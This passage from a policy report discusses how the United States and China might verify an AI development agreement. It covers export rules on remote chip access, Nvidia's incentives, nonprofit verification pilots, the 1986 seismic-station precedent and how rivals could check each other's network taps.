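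American law was also unclear on the subject. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department's earlier guidance treated providing computing power as a service outside the export rules, because the provider shipped nothing to the customer. Renting chips in Thailand might therefore have been legal when K3 was in training, but buying restricted servers could have required a licence.

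A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires data centres anywhere that use restricted American chips to get a licence before giving a company with Chinese headquarters, or a Chinese parent, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the maximum computing power of about 750 H100 chips. Data centres that share work count together, so the rule could apply to a developer that combines several sites. In their report on verification, Harack and colleagues deliberately made the pessimistic assumption that developers could train a model across several data centres with little loss of efficiency. If K3 was trained as reported, that assumption looks sensible.

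The rule relies on cloud providers to identify their customers. Exporters are expected to obtain records of a foreign data centre's customer checks, including each customer's ultimate owner, and must treat a refusal as a warning sign, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that sending advanced chips to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or Brazil now also generally requires a licence, except for qualifying American-owned buyers.

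A mutual agreement could use similar records, but it would have to cover American developers as well as Chinese ones. The country where the data centres are located could collect the records. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. China might accept records from the Malaysian government more readily than a report from Nvidia, but Malaysia would need the staff to check what its data centres declared.

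### Profit, Chinese chips and export control

A chipmaker earns more when it sells more chips, so it has a reason to resist an agreement that limits computing. Nvidia said in July that a proposed law on remote access could have "a material impact on our business", according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. At a December hearing, Senator Jim Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million fighting an earlier bill that would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones.

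The dispute over chip tracking suggests how profit might bias chipmakers' technical advice. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster cosponsors the bill and had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But less than three weeks after his interview, Nvidia made its own location software compulsory for neoclouds abroad, which makes his account more credible.

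Verification can also increase profits. Baker and colleagues argue that if governments could check how exported chips were used, they might replace bans on whole countries with narrower rules, and chipmakers could sell more. A firm would then have a strong reason to build tools that help its customers obtain licences, but much less reason to perfect a device that enforced a cap on training. Governments could specify the checks they needed and have outsiders try to break the equipment, though that safeguard is weaker if the same firms pay the outsiders.

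Nvidia's reach inside China is also shrinking. In August 2026, it described its revenue from Chinese data centres as near zero. Chinese companies still want its chips, partly because large servers with Chinese chips can take up to six months to arrive, but many of the Nvidia chips in China were smuggled in. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that smugglers have brought in hundreds of thousands. Fleet Intelligence covers little more than 100,000 chips worldwide, and buyers of smuggled chips have no reason to install it.

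A chipmaker can quickly lose track of its products, as the Qingyang servers show. According to Stan, a Beijing company that calls itself a drone distributor had bought them from an alcohol seller. Nvidia said neither was its customer. A census based on Nvidia's sales records would probably have missed these servers or listed them in the wrong location.

If export controls and Beijing's own policy move Chinese AI onto domestic chips, verification features inside Nvidia's products will reveal less and less about China. Huawei and other Chinese designers could add their own signing keys, but American inspectors would then have to trust Chinese manufacturers. Network taps and power meters would work with either country's chips, so they are a better basis for an agreement that has to cover both. Cloud providers in both countries would have to install them.

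A tool that began as export control will also have trouble becoming neutral. Fleet Intelligence helps Nvidia's customers prove their compliance to the Commerce Department, and its data goes to a service run by an American company. Nvidia made the software compulsory for foreign neoclouds but not American ones, and on the same day it announced a new team for national security and global intelligence. A Chinese official would have good reason to see Fleet Intelligence as a system for watching other countries.

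A mutual version of the software would need signing keys that no single company or government controlled, records that both sides could inspect, and a guarantee that data collected for the treaty would never reach export-control officials. Nvidia could contribute the chip interfaces and its experience of running checks on working data centres, but it has no public mandate to decide whether a state has broken an agreement, and neither side should rely on its word alone.

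## Universities, nonprofits and small engineering firms

Universities, nonprofits and small engineering firms have neither Nvidia's reach nor a government's authority, but they have produced many of the published designs for AI verification equipment. They can start work before any state has decided that it wants an agreement. They can also publish their designs for engineers in any country to examine, and can sometimes work with people in a rival state when the two governments are barely talking.

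Starting early matters because a government may not want to know whether a rule can be checked. In 1989 the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel wrote in *Arms Control Physics* that governments dislike sponsoring research on policies they have not yet chosen, since the results may undermine objections they want to raise later. He added that some officials valued independent scientists as scouts who explored technical questions that government experts could then take up quickly. His best example was an American nonprofit's project to install seismometers near the Soviet Union's main nuclear test site.

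### The seismic stations of 1986

In the summer of 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that his country would stop nuclear testing, and he hoped the United States would join him. The Reagan administration refused. Its main public objection was that nobody could verify a complete test ban. Small underground explosions were still hard to tell from earthquakes at a distance, as they had been during the 1963 talks.

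That autumn Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences who was close to Gorbachev, told von Hippel that Moscow might let an outside group install seismometers. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental nonprofit, was already proposing to do this in both countries. The Soviet foreign ministry found his plan unacceptable, and he was ready to give up until the head of another nonprofit suggested approaching the Academy instead.

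In May 1986 Velikhov and von Hippel organised a workshop in Moscow, where participants considered three plans. One required the United States to join the testing halt, and another needed the American government's support. NRDC could commit immediately, and on 28 May it signed an agreement with the Academy to put three stations around the main test site in each country.

NRDC then had a month to launch the project. It raised about $1 million in three weeks from foundations, individuals and the public, according to Cochran's *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987). The Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation were among the early donors. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) estimated the project's first-year cost at $2.4 million. The Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California lent most of the first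 instruments, and the US government granted an export licence in little more than a week.

The American seismologists reached Moscow on 4 July and set up the first station, in Kazakhstan, on 9 July. By the end of August three stations were running, each about 200 kilometres from the test site. The Soviet side then built permanent vaults, brought in power lines and drilled boreholes 70 to 100 metres into the granite, where there is less surface noise. Scripps ordered more than $600,000 worth of better equipment. NRDC expected the borehole instruments to detect explosions as small as a few tons at the test site, when the two countries' agreed limit was 150,000 tons.

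The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987 and insisted that the stations shut down around each test. A military official flew in a few days before each test to seal the instruments and returned the day after the explosion. The seismologists had trouble getting back to the remote sites to restart the stations, which were off about half the time in the first weeks. Cochran defended the project by saying that it aimed to show that stations could detect secret tests, and that NRDC now received advance notice of tests that Moscow had never announced before. But if the inspected party can switch off a station, inspectors cannot use it to rule out a second, undeclared explosion while it is off.

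The stations still recorded earthquakes, American tests in Nevada, industrial blasts and background noise. In September 1987 the two teams set off three large chemical explosions near the Soviet site to measure how sensitive the instruments were, as Cochran reported in *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*.

This work bore on the Reagan administration's accusation that Soviet tests had probably broken the 150-kiloton limit. The rock beneath the Kazakh site weakens seismic waves less than the rock beneath Nevada, so an explosion of the same size looks bigger from far away. Analysts who did not fully correct for this overestimated the size of Soviet tests. The first data from the stations were consistent with Soviet compliance, and the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reached the same conclusion in 1988 from a wider set of studies.

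### How the two governments reacted

Although the project was private, it needed official permission. In *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race*, von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025) recall strong opposition in the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership. The Communist Party formally endorsed the scientists' agreement on 9 July, the day the first station went up. In its resolution, *On building seismic stations* (CPSU Central Committee, 1986), the party also told its propaganda department to promote the project and arrange television coverage of a station.

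In Washington, parts of the executive branch quietly helped while the Pentagon objected. The administration would let Soviet seismologists visit the planned Nevada stations only if they first watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of the measuring method that Washington preferred. The seismologists refused. Their visas then limited them to seven days, and they chose the sites in California from slides, rock samples and geological maps. Americans had to install the Nevada instruments without them, which made the arrangement less equal than the agreement had intended.

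Colonel Ed Nawrocki, a Pentagon official, later explained the opposition. He said the administration had made verification its main public objection to a test ban because it was "such a 'showstopper'", and that NRDC was out to undermine that argument. He was right about NRDC's aim. Its stated purpose was to demonstrate that verification was no obstacle to a ban, a conclusion it should have reached only after taking the measurements.

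### What the project changed

The clearest effect was on the official monitoring network. In June 1987 NRDC and the Academy agreed to move the three stations to other parts of the Soviet Union and add two more. In April 1988 a consortium of American universities and the US Geological Survey took over the American side with government money, keeping Scripps as the main contractor. By 1990 the negotiators working on verification rules for the 150-kiloton treaty had named three Soviet stations for measuring tests. Two of them, Arti and Obninsk, had begun under the NRDC agreement, according to Cochran's *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* (1990).

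The political effects are harder to measure. On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest American nuclear tests for a year, the first time it had adopted a binding halt. NRDC says the stations persuaded several moderate members, but the provision was dropped in negotiations with the Senate. Von Hippel thought the project had more political impact than Gorbachev's testing halt because it showed, before the two countries concluded the 1987 missile treaty, that Moscow would accept monitoring on Soviet soil. Von Hippel and colleagues also link the project to the 1992 American testing halt and the 1996 test-ban treaty. They took part in the events they describe, and the end of the Cold War would have helped bring about both measures anyway.

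NRDC and the Academy then ran a more sensitive experiment. In July 1989 American physicists placed a radiation detector on a missile launcher aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, directly above a nuclear warhead. After measuring for about 20 minutes, they could tell that the warhead's uranium was highly enriched and that some of it had probably come from recycled reactor fuel. No government had knowingly let outsiders bring such a detector so close to one of its warheads before. The experiment showed why later projects hid the raw measurements behind an information barrier.

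NRDC's seismometers could work 200 kilometres from the test site, whereas a network tap for AI verification has to go inside the data centre. NRDC also had a partner, Velikhov, who could reach Gorbachev. About 40 researchers and representatives of companies, think tanks and nonprofits, at a Berkeley workshop initiated by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, judged that mainland China had a small but growing AI safety community and almost nobody working on verification for treaties. A Chinese university might supply good engineers, but no Chinese equivalent of Velikhov has yet come forward.

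### Two pilots and a workshop

At the Berkeley workshop, most participants agreed on a minimum design much like Cankaya's, with add-on devices in the data centre and a sealed group of computers to check the declared work. Participants disagreed on whether having such a system ready would change political leaders' decisions.

Amodo, the Sheffield firm that Milton runs, is one of two small firms that have started to build parts of this system. It is combining network taps and recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The firm describes the pilot as work in progress and gives no measure of how well it catches cheating.

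A data centre secretly training a model would have to store the accumulating changes to the model somewhere, so an inspector might demand that it regularly erase its memory. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a test on a tray of H200s. The verifier sends enough random numbers to fill the whole memory, then asks for them back. Random numbers cannot be compressed, so a machine that returns them all has no room left for anything else.

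Amodo wants a wipe to take minutes. An outside estimate based on its first results is about 24 hours for a full rack, with more than 100 terabytes still unwiped. Moving the storage drives out of the rack might cut the time to less than an hour. Even then, the data centre would lose up to an hour of work at every wipe, so the method needs to become much faster before anyone could use it often.

The second firm, Lucid Computing, is setting up a testbed inside a government-funded research institute in Europe. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a first configuration of two servers, each with eight H100 chips, running the institute's normal work. The equipment should support claims about where the chips are, what they are being used for, and which model they have loaded.

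In Lucid's design, a small processor on each server starts before the rest of the machine, checks the firmware and signs readings of power use. A special network card measures and limits traffic. Another computer in the cluster compares these signals with a signed list of declared jobs and issues a receipt. Lucid keeps measurements of the traffic but no full copy of it, which protects customers better than Cankaya's scheme does. But the work can't be rerun without a full copy, so Lucid plans separate trials of recomputation.

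The most valuable part of the plan is that one organisation builds the equipment and another attacks it. The host institute chooses the attacks, and Lucid does not see the test plan in advance. Before testing, the two sides agree how they will publish the results, including failures. The planned attacks include forged attestations, false power readings, hidden network routes and physical tampering. According to an Amodo assessment that Lucid cites, recomputation had undergone no such hostile testing.

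Within 18 months, Lucid aims to estimate computing from power use to within 10% of a benchmark, and to detect when someone moves a chip or sends too much traffic. A 10% error is reasonable for a first device but large for a treaty, because at a site with 10,000 chips it could hide as much work as 1,000 chips can do.

Lucid's account describes a plan and reports no test results. Lucid says that the system is not ready for a treaty and that scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips is an unsolved problem. With eight chips in each server, 100,000 chips would need 12,500 sets of devices, and a team that checked 50 sets a day would take 250 days to inspect them all once.

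Universities are working on the less settled methods. In May 2026 FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, two American nonprofits, held a workshop for more than 100 researchers and engineers alongside a major academic security conference. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) summarises the event. Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that recomputes a model's answers despite small differences between runs. Researchers at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab discussed how to prove how much computing went into a model without revealing the model. Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute showed ways to detect physical tampering with chips.

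The easiest of these tools to fund may be one that proves which model is answering a request. Customers and auditors already want this, and according to the workshop's summary it is feasible with current methods. However, it would not detect hidden training, and much of the other work is not ready for large data centres.

### Why open designs can earn trust

When China became suspicious of the H20 chip, Nvidia could offer little besides its word. A nonprofit that publishes its design can offer more, because the suspicious side can build its own device instead of trusting the nonprofit's. Cankaya recommends that each side treat every digital chip it did not make at home as untrusted. Each country can then build a network tap from the same public design and use it to hash the same traffic, and if the hashes differ, something is wrong.

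*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a network-tap design published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, applies the same idea to random numbers. The two sides sometimes need a number that neither has chosen, and they can generate it with a standard coin-flip protocol. Each side secretly picks a number and sends the other a hash of it, then both reveal their numbers and combine them. Neither can control the result, because each committed to its number before seeing the other's.

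Hashes would miss information that a cheat hid in tiny delays between data packets or in little-used parts of the packet headers. The same design includes a separate gateway device meant to remove these signals before the traffic leaves the building. Because the specification is published, anyone can look for a signal that would get through.

Public criticism has already caught at least one mistake in a related idea. In the summer of 2026 a self-described non-expert argued online that zero-knowledge proofs might be affordable after all. If a proof costs a million times as much computing as the original answer, but the inspected party has to prove only one word-fragment in a billion, the extra cost is

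1,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.1%

of the data centre's computing. A commenter who had consulted specialists replied that each proof must also cover all the earlier text that the model was reading. With about 10,000 fragments of earlier text, the cost rises to ten times everything the data centre does. The commenter added that better methods were apparently on the way.

Publishing the design also helps attackers. Cankaya notes that a state could build a copy of the whole system and practise defeating it in secret until an attack worked reliably. But keeping the design secret would give little protection in a mutual agreement, since the inspected state would have the equipment in its own building and could study it. The system should therefore remain secure even when the attacker knows the design. The choice of samples must stay unpredictable and private keys must stay private, but neither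 requires a secret design.

An open design also doesn't show that a particular box in a particular data centre matches it. Somebody has to watch the box during manufacture, transport and installation, and guard it afterwards. A publication can describe these precautions, but enforcing them takes a state or a treaty organisation.

### What small groups lack

Small groups struggle to get enough modern hardware to test at a realistic scale. Lucid's testbed has 16 chips and Amodo's pilot has one rack, while the agreements they hope to support would cover sites with tens of thousands of chips. Some problems, such as those with the timing of messages across a large network, may appear only at that size. These groups could borrow time on bigger machines from governments or companies, but they would then depend on the goodwill of an organisation they might later help to check.

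They also have little experience defending equipment against an intelligence service. Academic security researchers find many serious flaws, but a hostile state could also bribe an engineer, intercept a shipment or break into a small firm's computers and alter its code. NRDC did not have to worry much about this, because a false reading from one of its seismometers would have conflicted with readings from stations in other countries. By contrast, a tap inside a data centre may be the only instrument measuring its traffic. Lucid's arrangement with a separate attack team helps, but the host institute would need people with experience of state-level hacking for the test to be realistic.

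No university or nonprofit can compel access. Lucid is working with an operator who agreed to host Lucid's equipment, and a willing host has no reason to hide anything. NRDC had the support of the Soviet leadership and still lost data whenever the military sealed the instruments. It could protest or publish the gaps in its data, but it had no treaty right to demand that the stations stay on.

These groups also lack a mandate. Amodo says it needs companies and governments to tell it which claims about AI work are most important to check, because some tools are useful for only one kind of rule. Without that guidance, engineers and their few donors are making choices that will shape what a future treaty can cover. Some of the groups also campaign for a particular outcome. Cankaya's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants an international agreement to prevent superintelligence,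 just as NRDC wanted a test ban. A sceptical official could reasonably ask whether such a group would publish evidence that its preferred treaty could not be verified.

The best protection is to have someone without that commitment run the tests and publish the failures, as Lucid plans. NRDC's critics could also check its seismic findings against other studies, which supported those findings. AI verification does not yet have comparable independent data, so a successful demonstration by one of its advocates deserves less confidence than the seismic results did.

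### What they can hand over

Small groups can develop much of what a later institution would need. Lucid intends to publish common formats for job lists and receipts, installation instructions, its attack methods and an account of which claims survived testing. A government or secretariat could use most of this even if it chose a different rule from the ones Lucid tested. A record of which attacks succeeded and which failed would also help negotiators avoid a rule that no equipment can check.

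Trained people may be even more valuable, since few engineers work on the subject. The organisers of the May workshop offered quick research grants, and Amodo, Lucid and RAND, an American research institute, were hiring engineers to build prototypes. Someone who has spent two years at a university trying to defeat a network tap could later work for a national institute or train inspectors for a treaty organisation.

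These groups cannot run a binding system, and NRDC recognised this early. It called itself an "honest broker" and said in 1986 that it was interested in handing the project to the US government. Less than two years later the government was paying for the network. Cochran told the Senate that by 1990 the stations would operate during every Soviet test, whereas the Soviet military had previously switched NRDC's instruments off for some tests.

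## Whether China and other rivals would accept equipment they did not build

A university or a small firm can publish the design of a network tap, but a government still has to let the device into its country's data centres. People who work on verification disagree about when a rival would do that. Some think a state can trust a good enough design whoever made it. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* takes this view, describing technology that would let the two countries pace AI development without "having to naively trust one another". Others think a rival will accept only equipment it helped to build. They can point to the H20 episode, when Nvidia could offer little more than its word in response to Chinese suspicions.

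If a good design is enough for rivals to accept equipment they did not build, one capable national team could supply both sides. Otherwise, every sensitive part needs a joint team or two separate builders, which would take longer and cost more.

### Four checks on a rival's device

The inspected party fears that a tap will send out its secrets, and the checking party fears that it will miss forbidden work. Engineers have proposed four checks to address these fears, but each leaves some doubt.

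Before anyone builds the device, engineers from both sides can inspect the design. Aarne and Petrie propose that the designers justify every choice, so that a feature with no good purpose would stand out. They doubt that existing commercial security chips would pass, because chipmakers rush new products to market and buyers can rarely judge a chip's security. Open-source projects such as OpenTitan, which designs security chips in public, would be a better starting point, though they need more money.

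A review works best on software and chip logic, where mathematical proof can show that a design does what its specification requires. It works less well on the tamper-resistant enclosure around the chip, because physical security is a less developed science. Aarne and Petrie think rivals may have to design this part together from the start. They also accept that a sufficiently suspicious state might reject any existing design, no matter how carefully the state's own engineers had reviewed it.

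The equipment delivered to a data centre may not match the design. To guard against this, the maker can deliver more units than the site needs. The side that distrusts the maker picks some at random, takes them apart, and installs the rest. The maker cannot know which units will be inspected, so every doctored unit risks discovery.

Suppose ten taps arrive and the inspected party takes five apart. If one is doctored, the chance of finding it is 50%. If three are doctored, the chance that all of them escape is

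(5/10) × (4/9) × (3/8) = 1/12

or about 8%, so the chance of finding at least one is about 92%. A country that expected to find no more than one bad unit could take nine of the ten apart and raise its chance from 50% to 90%. Destroying that many is affordable when a site needs only a few taps on its outside cables. It would be much more expensive under a scheme that Baker and colleagues sketch, which puts a tap on every AI chip, or at least on every server.

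For devices made in such quantities, Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one in a thousand. If a cheat slips 1,000 doctored devices into production, the chance of sampling at least one is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. With 100 doctored devices, it falls to about 10%. Sampling at this rate is useful against a state that wants to train a forbidden model, because training takes many chips. It offers little protection against the theft of a finished model, because Aarne and Petrie think one compromised device might be enough for that.

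Taking a unit apart also reveals only the flaws that the laboratory can detect. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the ways of checking a chip from design through manufacture and concludes that no single technique is enough to protect it. An attacker might corrupt a block of circuitry that the designer bought from another company, replace the silicon inside the package, or change the chemical treatment of a few transistors without altering the wiring. Software updates cannot fix such flaws.

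Each side can hash the same traffic with its own tap, as Cankaya recommends, so that neither has to rely on the other's chips. A mismatch would not show which device is at fault, and a party that wanted to avoid a check could make its own device fail. The agreement would therefore need a rule for repeated mismatches, such as replacing both taps and sampling more of the work from the period when they occurred.

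The consequences of a mismatch should depend on where the device sits. Aarne and Petrie's paired processors beside the AI chip would lock it when their outputs disagreed, so either bloc could stop the other's chips by making its own processor misbehave. A mismatch between two network taps only has to start an investigation. Aarne and Petrie also consider having each bloc build the enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want to make them hard to escape. They reject this arrangement for the processors because a hidden flaw might let the maker restrict its rival's chips.

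Finally, the inspected party can watch everything the device sends, since an optical splitter gives it the same hashes the checking party receives. The design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) also guards against a subtler leak.

A doctored processor could leak secrets through the timing of correct hashes, sending some slightly early and others slightly late in a pattern that a receiver could decode. To prevent this, the hashes pass through another device, controlled by the inspected party, which releases them on a fixed schedule. The checking party has a splitter after that device to confirm that it did not alter the hashes. Each side can then rely on its own components and monitor the other's, so they don't need a processor that both trust.

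The design protects the inspected party's secrets better than it protects the checking party against a cheat. An AI model's answers vary a little from run to run, and a cheat could choose among the acceptable variations to spell out a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits could still leak this way in each token, the word-fragment in which a model writes, even after recomputation. For a site with 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that comes to

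200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

At that rate, somebody could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is the worst case, with every chip busy and the cheat controlling every answer. Recomputing the answers exactly, as Cankaya has done on several kinds of Nvidia chip, could prevent most of this leakage. Faking hardware failures would leak far less, about 1,000 bits a day.

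The design is also untested on real equipment. A software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a single typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Cankaya and colleagues cite commercial systems that already process traffic at such speeds, so closing the gap looks like an engineering problem. Signals that leave by radio, through the power line or as changes in heat are harder to rule out, because a tap on a fibre would not record them.

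### The Joint Verification Experiment

These checks reduce what a state has to take on trust, but the rival's equipment still has to go into the building. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem with a 1974 treaty that limited nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, which they had not yet ratified, because they preferred different ways of measuring an explosion.

The American method required access to the test site. Scientists ran a cable down a hole close to the bomb, and the shock wave from the explosion crushed it from the bottom upwards. They used electrical pulses to measure how fast the cable was getting shorter, because a larger explosion crushes it faster. Soviet officials favoured seismic stations, which do not require visitors near the bomb but depend on the disputed correction for the local rock.

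In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union measured two nuclear explosions both on site and with distant seismic stations. Their scientists first visited each other's test sites in January, and the governments signed an agreement on the experiment at the Moscow summit in May. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August and the second in Kazakhstan on 14 September. At each test, the visiting scientists took on-site measurements with their own equipment.

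The results helped the negotiators write a new protocol, which the two presidents signed in June 1990. It allowed both cable measurements of larger tests and seismic stations on the other side's territory, so neither government had to give up its preferred method. The treaty took effect that December, 16 years after it was signed.

This case gives some support to the view that rivals must be involved from the start, since both governments planned the experiment and each could test its own method on the other's ground. But it does not show that a state accepts only equipment it helped to build, because each host let a foreign team put foreign instruments close to a nuclear explosive. The bargain depended on equal access and on each side trusting the readings from its own instruments.

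The two governments also had advantages that Washington and Beijing lack on AI. They already had a treaty with a numerical limit, and their relations were improving quickly, so nobody can say how much of the 1990 result came from the experiment. The visitors measured one explosion at each site and left, whereas a network tap would stay for years beside work that its host considers valuable and secret.

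### What an honest device gives away

Even a device with no hidden function could reveal too much to a rival. The August article in War on the Rocks recommends a safeguard it calls "filterability," which separates the answer about compliance from all other information and lets the inspected party confirm the separation.

The article starts from research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control agreements are rare. A state needs to see enough of its rival's activities to know that the rival is complying, but the same access may expose the rival's weaknesses, which the first state could exploit in a war. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missiles in silos, which are large and stay in one place, with biological weapons. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may be full of legitimate commercial secrets.

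An AI data centre has some features of each. It is a large building that uses a lot of power, like a missile site, but the same chips may serve customers, intelligence analysts and the military. An inspector checking only whether a training run stayed below a limit might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected and how busy they are. A rival could use the answers to work out how fast the country can assemble computing power and which sites do national security work.

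The proposed tools differ in how easily they meet the requirement. A hash reveals nothing useful about the message behind it, but a busy site produces more hashes, so a rival could tell from their number when the site is busy. An operator could hide this by sending hashes at a constant rate and filling the gaps with hashes of empty records. Power readings are harder to filter, because the ones that reveal a training run also show when it started and how long it lasted. The raw readings would have to stay inside the building, and only a yes or no could leave.

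Better AI makes the trade-off between verification and secrecy harder, because it helps a rival extract secrets from the same records that reveal cheating. If the parties respond by sharing less, they become less certain that the others are complying, and domestic opponents can demand more inspection or reject the agreement.

Joint construction would not stop a power meter's normal readings from showing a rival too much. Even if Chinese and American engineers designed the meter together and both were sure that it had no backdoor, either government could refuse it because of what those readings would reveal.

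### China's public position

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes exclusive groups that keep other countries from developing AI, and states that all countries have an equal right to develop and use it. That position does not rule out verification, but it makes it hard for Beijing to accept a system that an American-led coalition designed and offered for signature, especially if the coalition also restricted China's access to chips.

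Chinese leaders have since asked for more international cooperation on AI risks. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes President Xi Jinping calling for "a consensus-based global governance framework" and for "technological monitoring" and early warning systems. MIRI campaigns for an international agreement and chose these statements because they are encouraging. The quotes also don't specify who would do the monitoring, and Xi could have meant only that each government should monitor its own companies.

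AI Safety in China reports that before the May summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, proposed a "race to the top" on safety and said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". This sounds more like testing before release than a cap on development. In February, Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. She is a former vice foreign minister, so she speaks with some authority but no longer represents the government.

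China's domestic rules provide little support for foreign inspections. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee first published in 2024, gives companies guidance on managing risks. It does not give outside evaluators standing access to companies' models or data centres, so foreign inspectors would need a new legal basis.

### What the summits produced

The May summit in Beijing produced the agreement to start an AI dialogue. China announced it as a formal result, but the US had issued no matching statement when Asia Society published its analysis. The Chinese announcement gave no details of what the dialogue would cover. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said it would aim to keep powerful AI models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. That goal would not require either government to inspect the other.

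In September the United States and China agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote about "Super Intelligence" and China's State Council about AI, even though the White House had said that both sides agreed to use its term. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report.

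On 10 November, Bessent described a fuller agenda in which he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing test methods could be useful preparation, because two governments can't verify a safety test until they agree on what counts as passing it. But the comparison wouldn't require either side to open a data centre.

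Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported that Trump told NBC they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on superintelligence but "didn't get into the definition". *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet Global Times, reported that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control.

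Bessent then told CNBC that both presidents had agreed that people must take part in any decision to launch a major military operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in the written statements after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very difficult because an inspector would have little evidence of whether an officer considered a decision or simply approved a machine's recommendation.

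The September texts don't mention verification, and officials have not described any discussion of it since. The two governments could still add it. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that the two sides agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for their relationship, and the presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

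### American reluctance

There is at least as much reason to ask whether the United States would admit Chinese equipment as whether China would admit American equipment, which is the focus of much of the discussion. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA. Admitting a treaty organisation's inspector to an American data centre would be hard to reconcile with that statement.

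The administration tightened its restrictions on China three days before the Shenzhen meeting, when the Commerce Department announced the new limits on renting advanced chips abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed them. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government that holds this view has a reason to keep its methods from a rival, and may see little value in the mutual warning that the War on the Rocks article assumes both sides want.

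American critics also distrust China's motives. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes their concern that Beijing, which they believe has a record of dissembling on arms control, would use talks mainly to complain about export controls. The only round of AI talks under the Biden administration, in Geneva in 2024, made no meaningful progress, and Foreign Ministry officials rather than technical experts led the Chinese delegation. ChinaFile adds that China has since paid more attention to the risks of advanced AI.

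Verification could answer one American objection. When the journalist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance in 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Reagan's officials made a similar argument against a nuclear test ban. The seismic stations of 1986 weakened that argument but did not bring about a ban. A working tap might likewise remove one reason for refusing an agreement without removing the wish to stay ahead.

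### A joint test of one device

The disagreement about whose equipment a rival would accept persists partly because nobody has asked two rival governments to examine the same device. The US and China could test one together without any agreement to limit AI. The network tap is the best candidate, because its design is public and it works with any country's chips. Cankaya and colleagues think a basic demonstration would need only one server answering requests, one tap and one server for checking.

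The test could follow the 1988 pattern, with one site in each country. Each host would supply its own chips, which would avoid sending restricted American hardware to China. It would run a model that anyone can download. Each visiting team would bring ten taps, and the host would take five apart, choose one of the others and install that one next to its own tap.

Engineers could compare three arrangements on the same cable:

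- a tap that the visitors built and the hosts inspected
- a tap that engineers from both countries designed together
- two taps, one from each country, that must produce the same hashes

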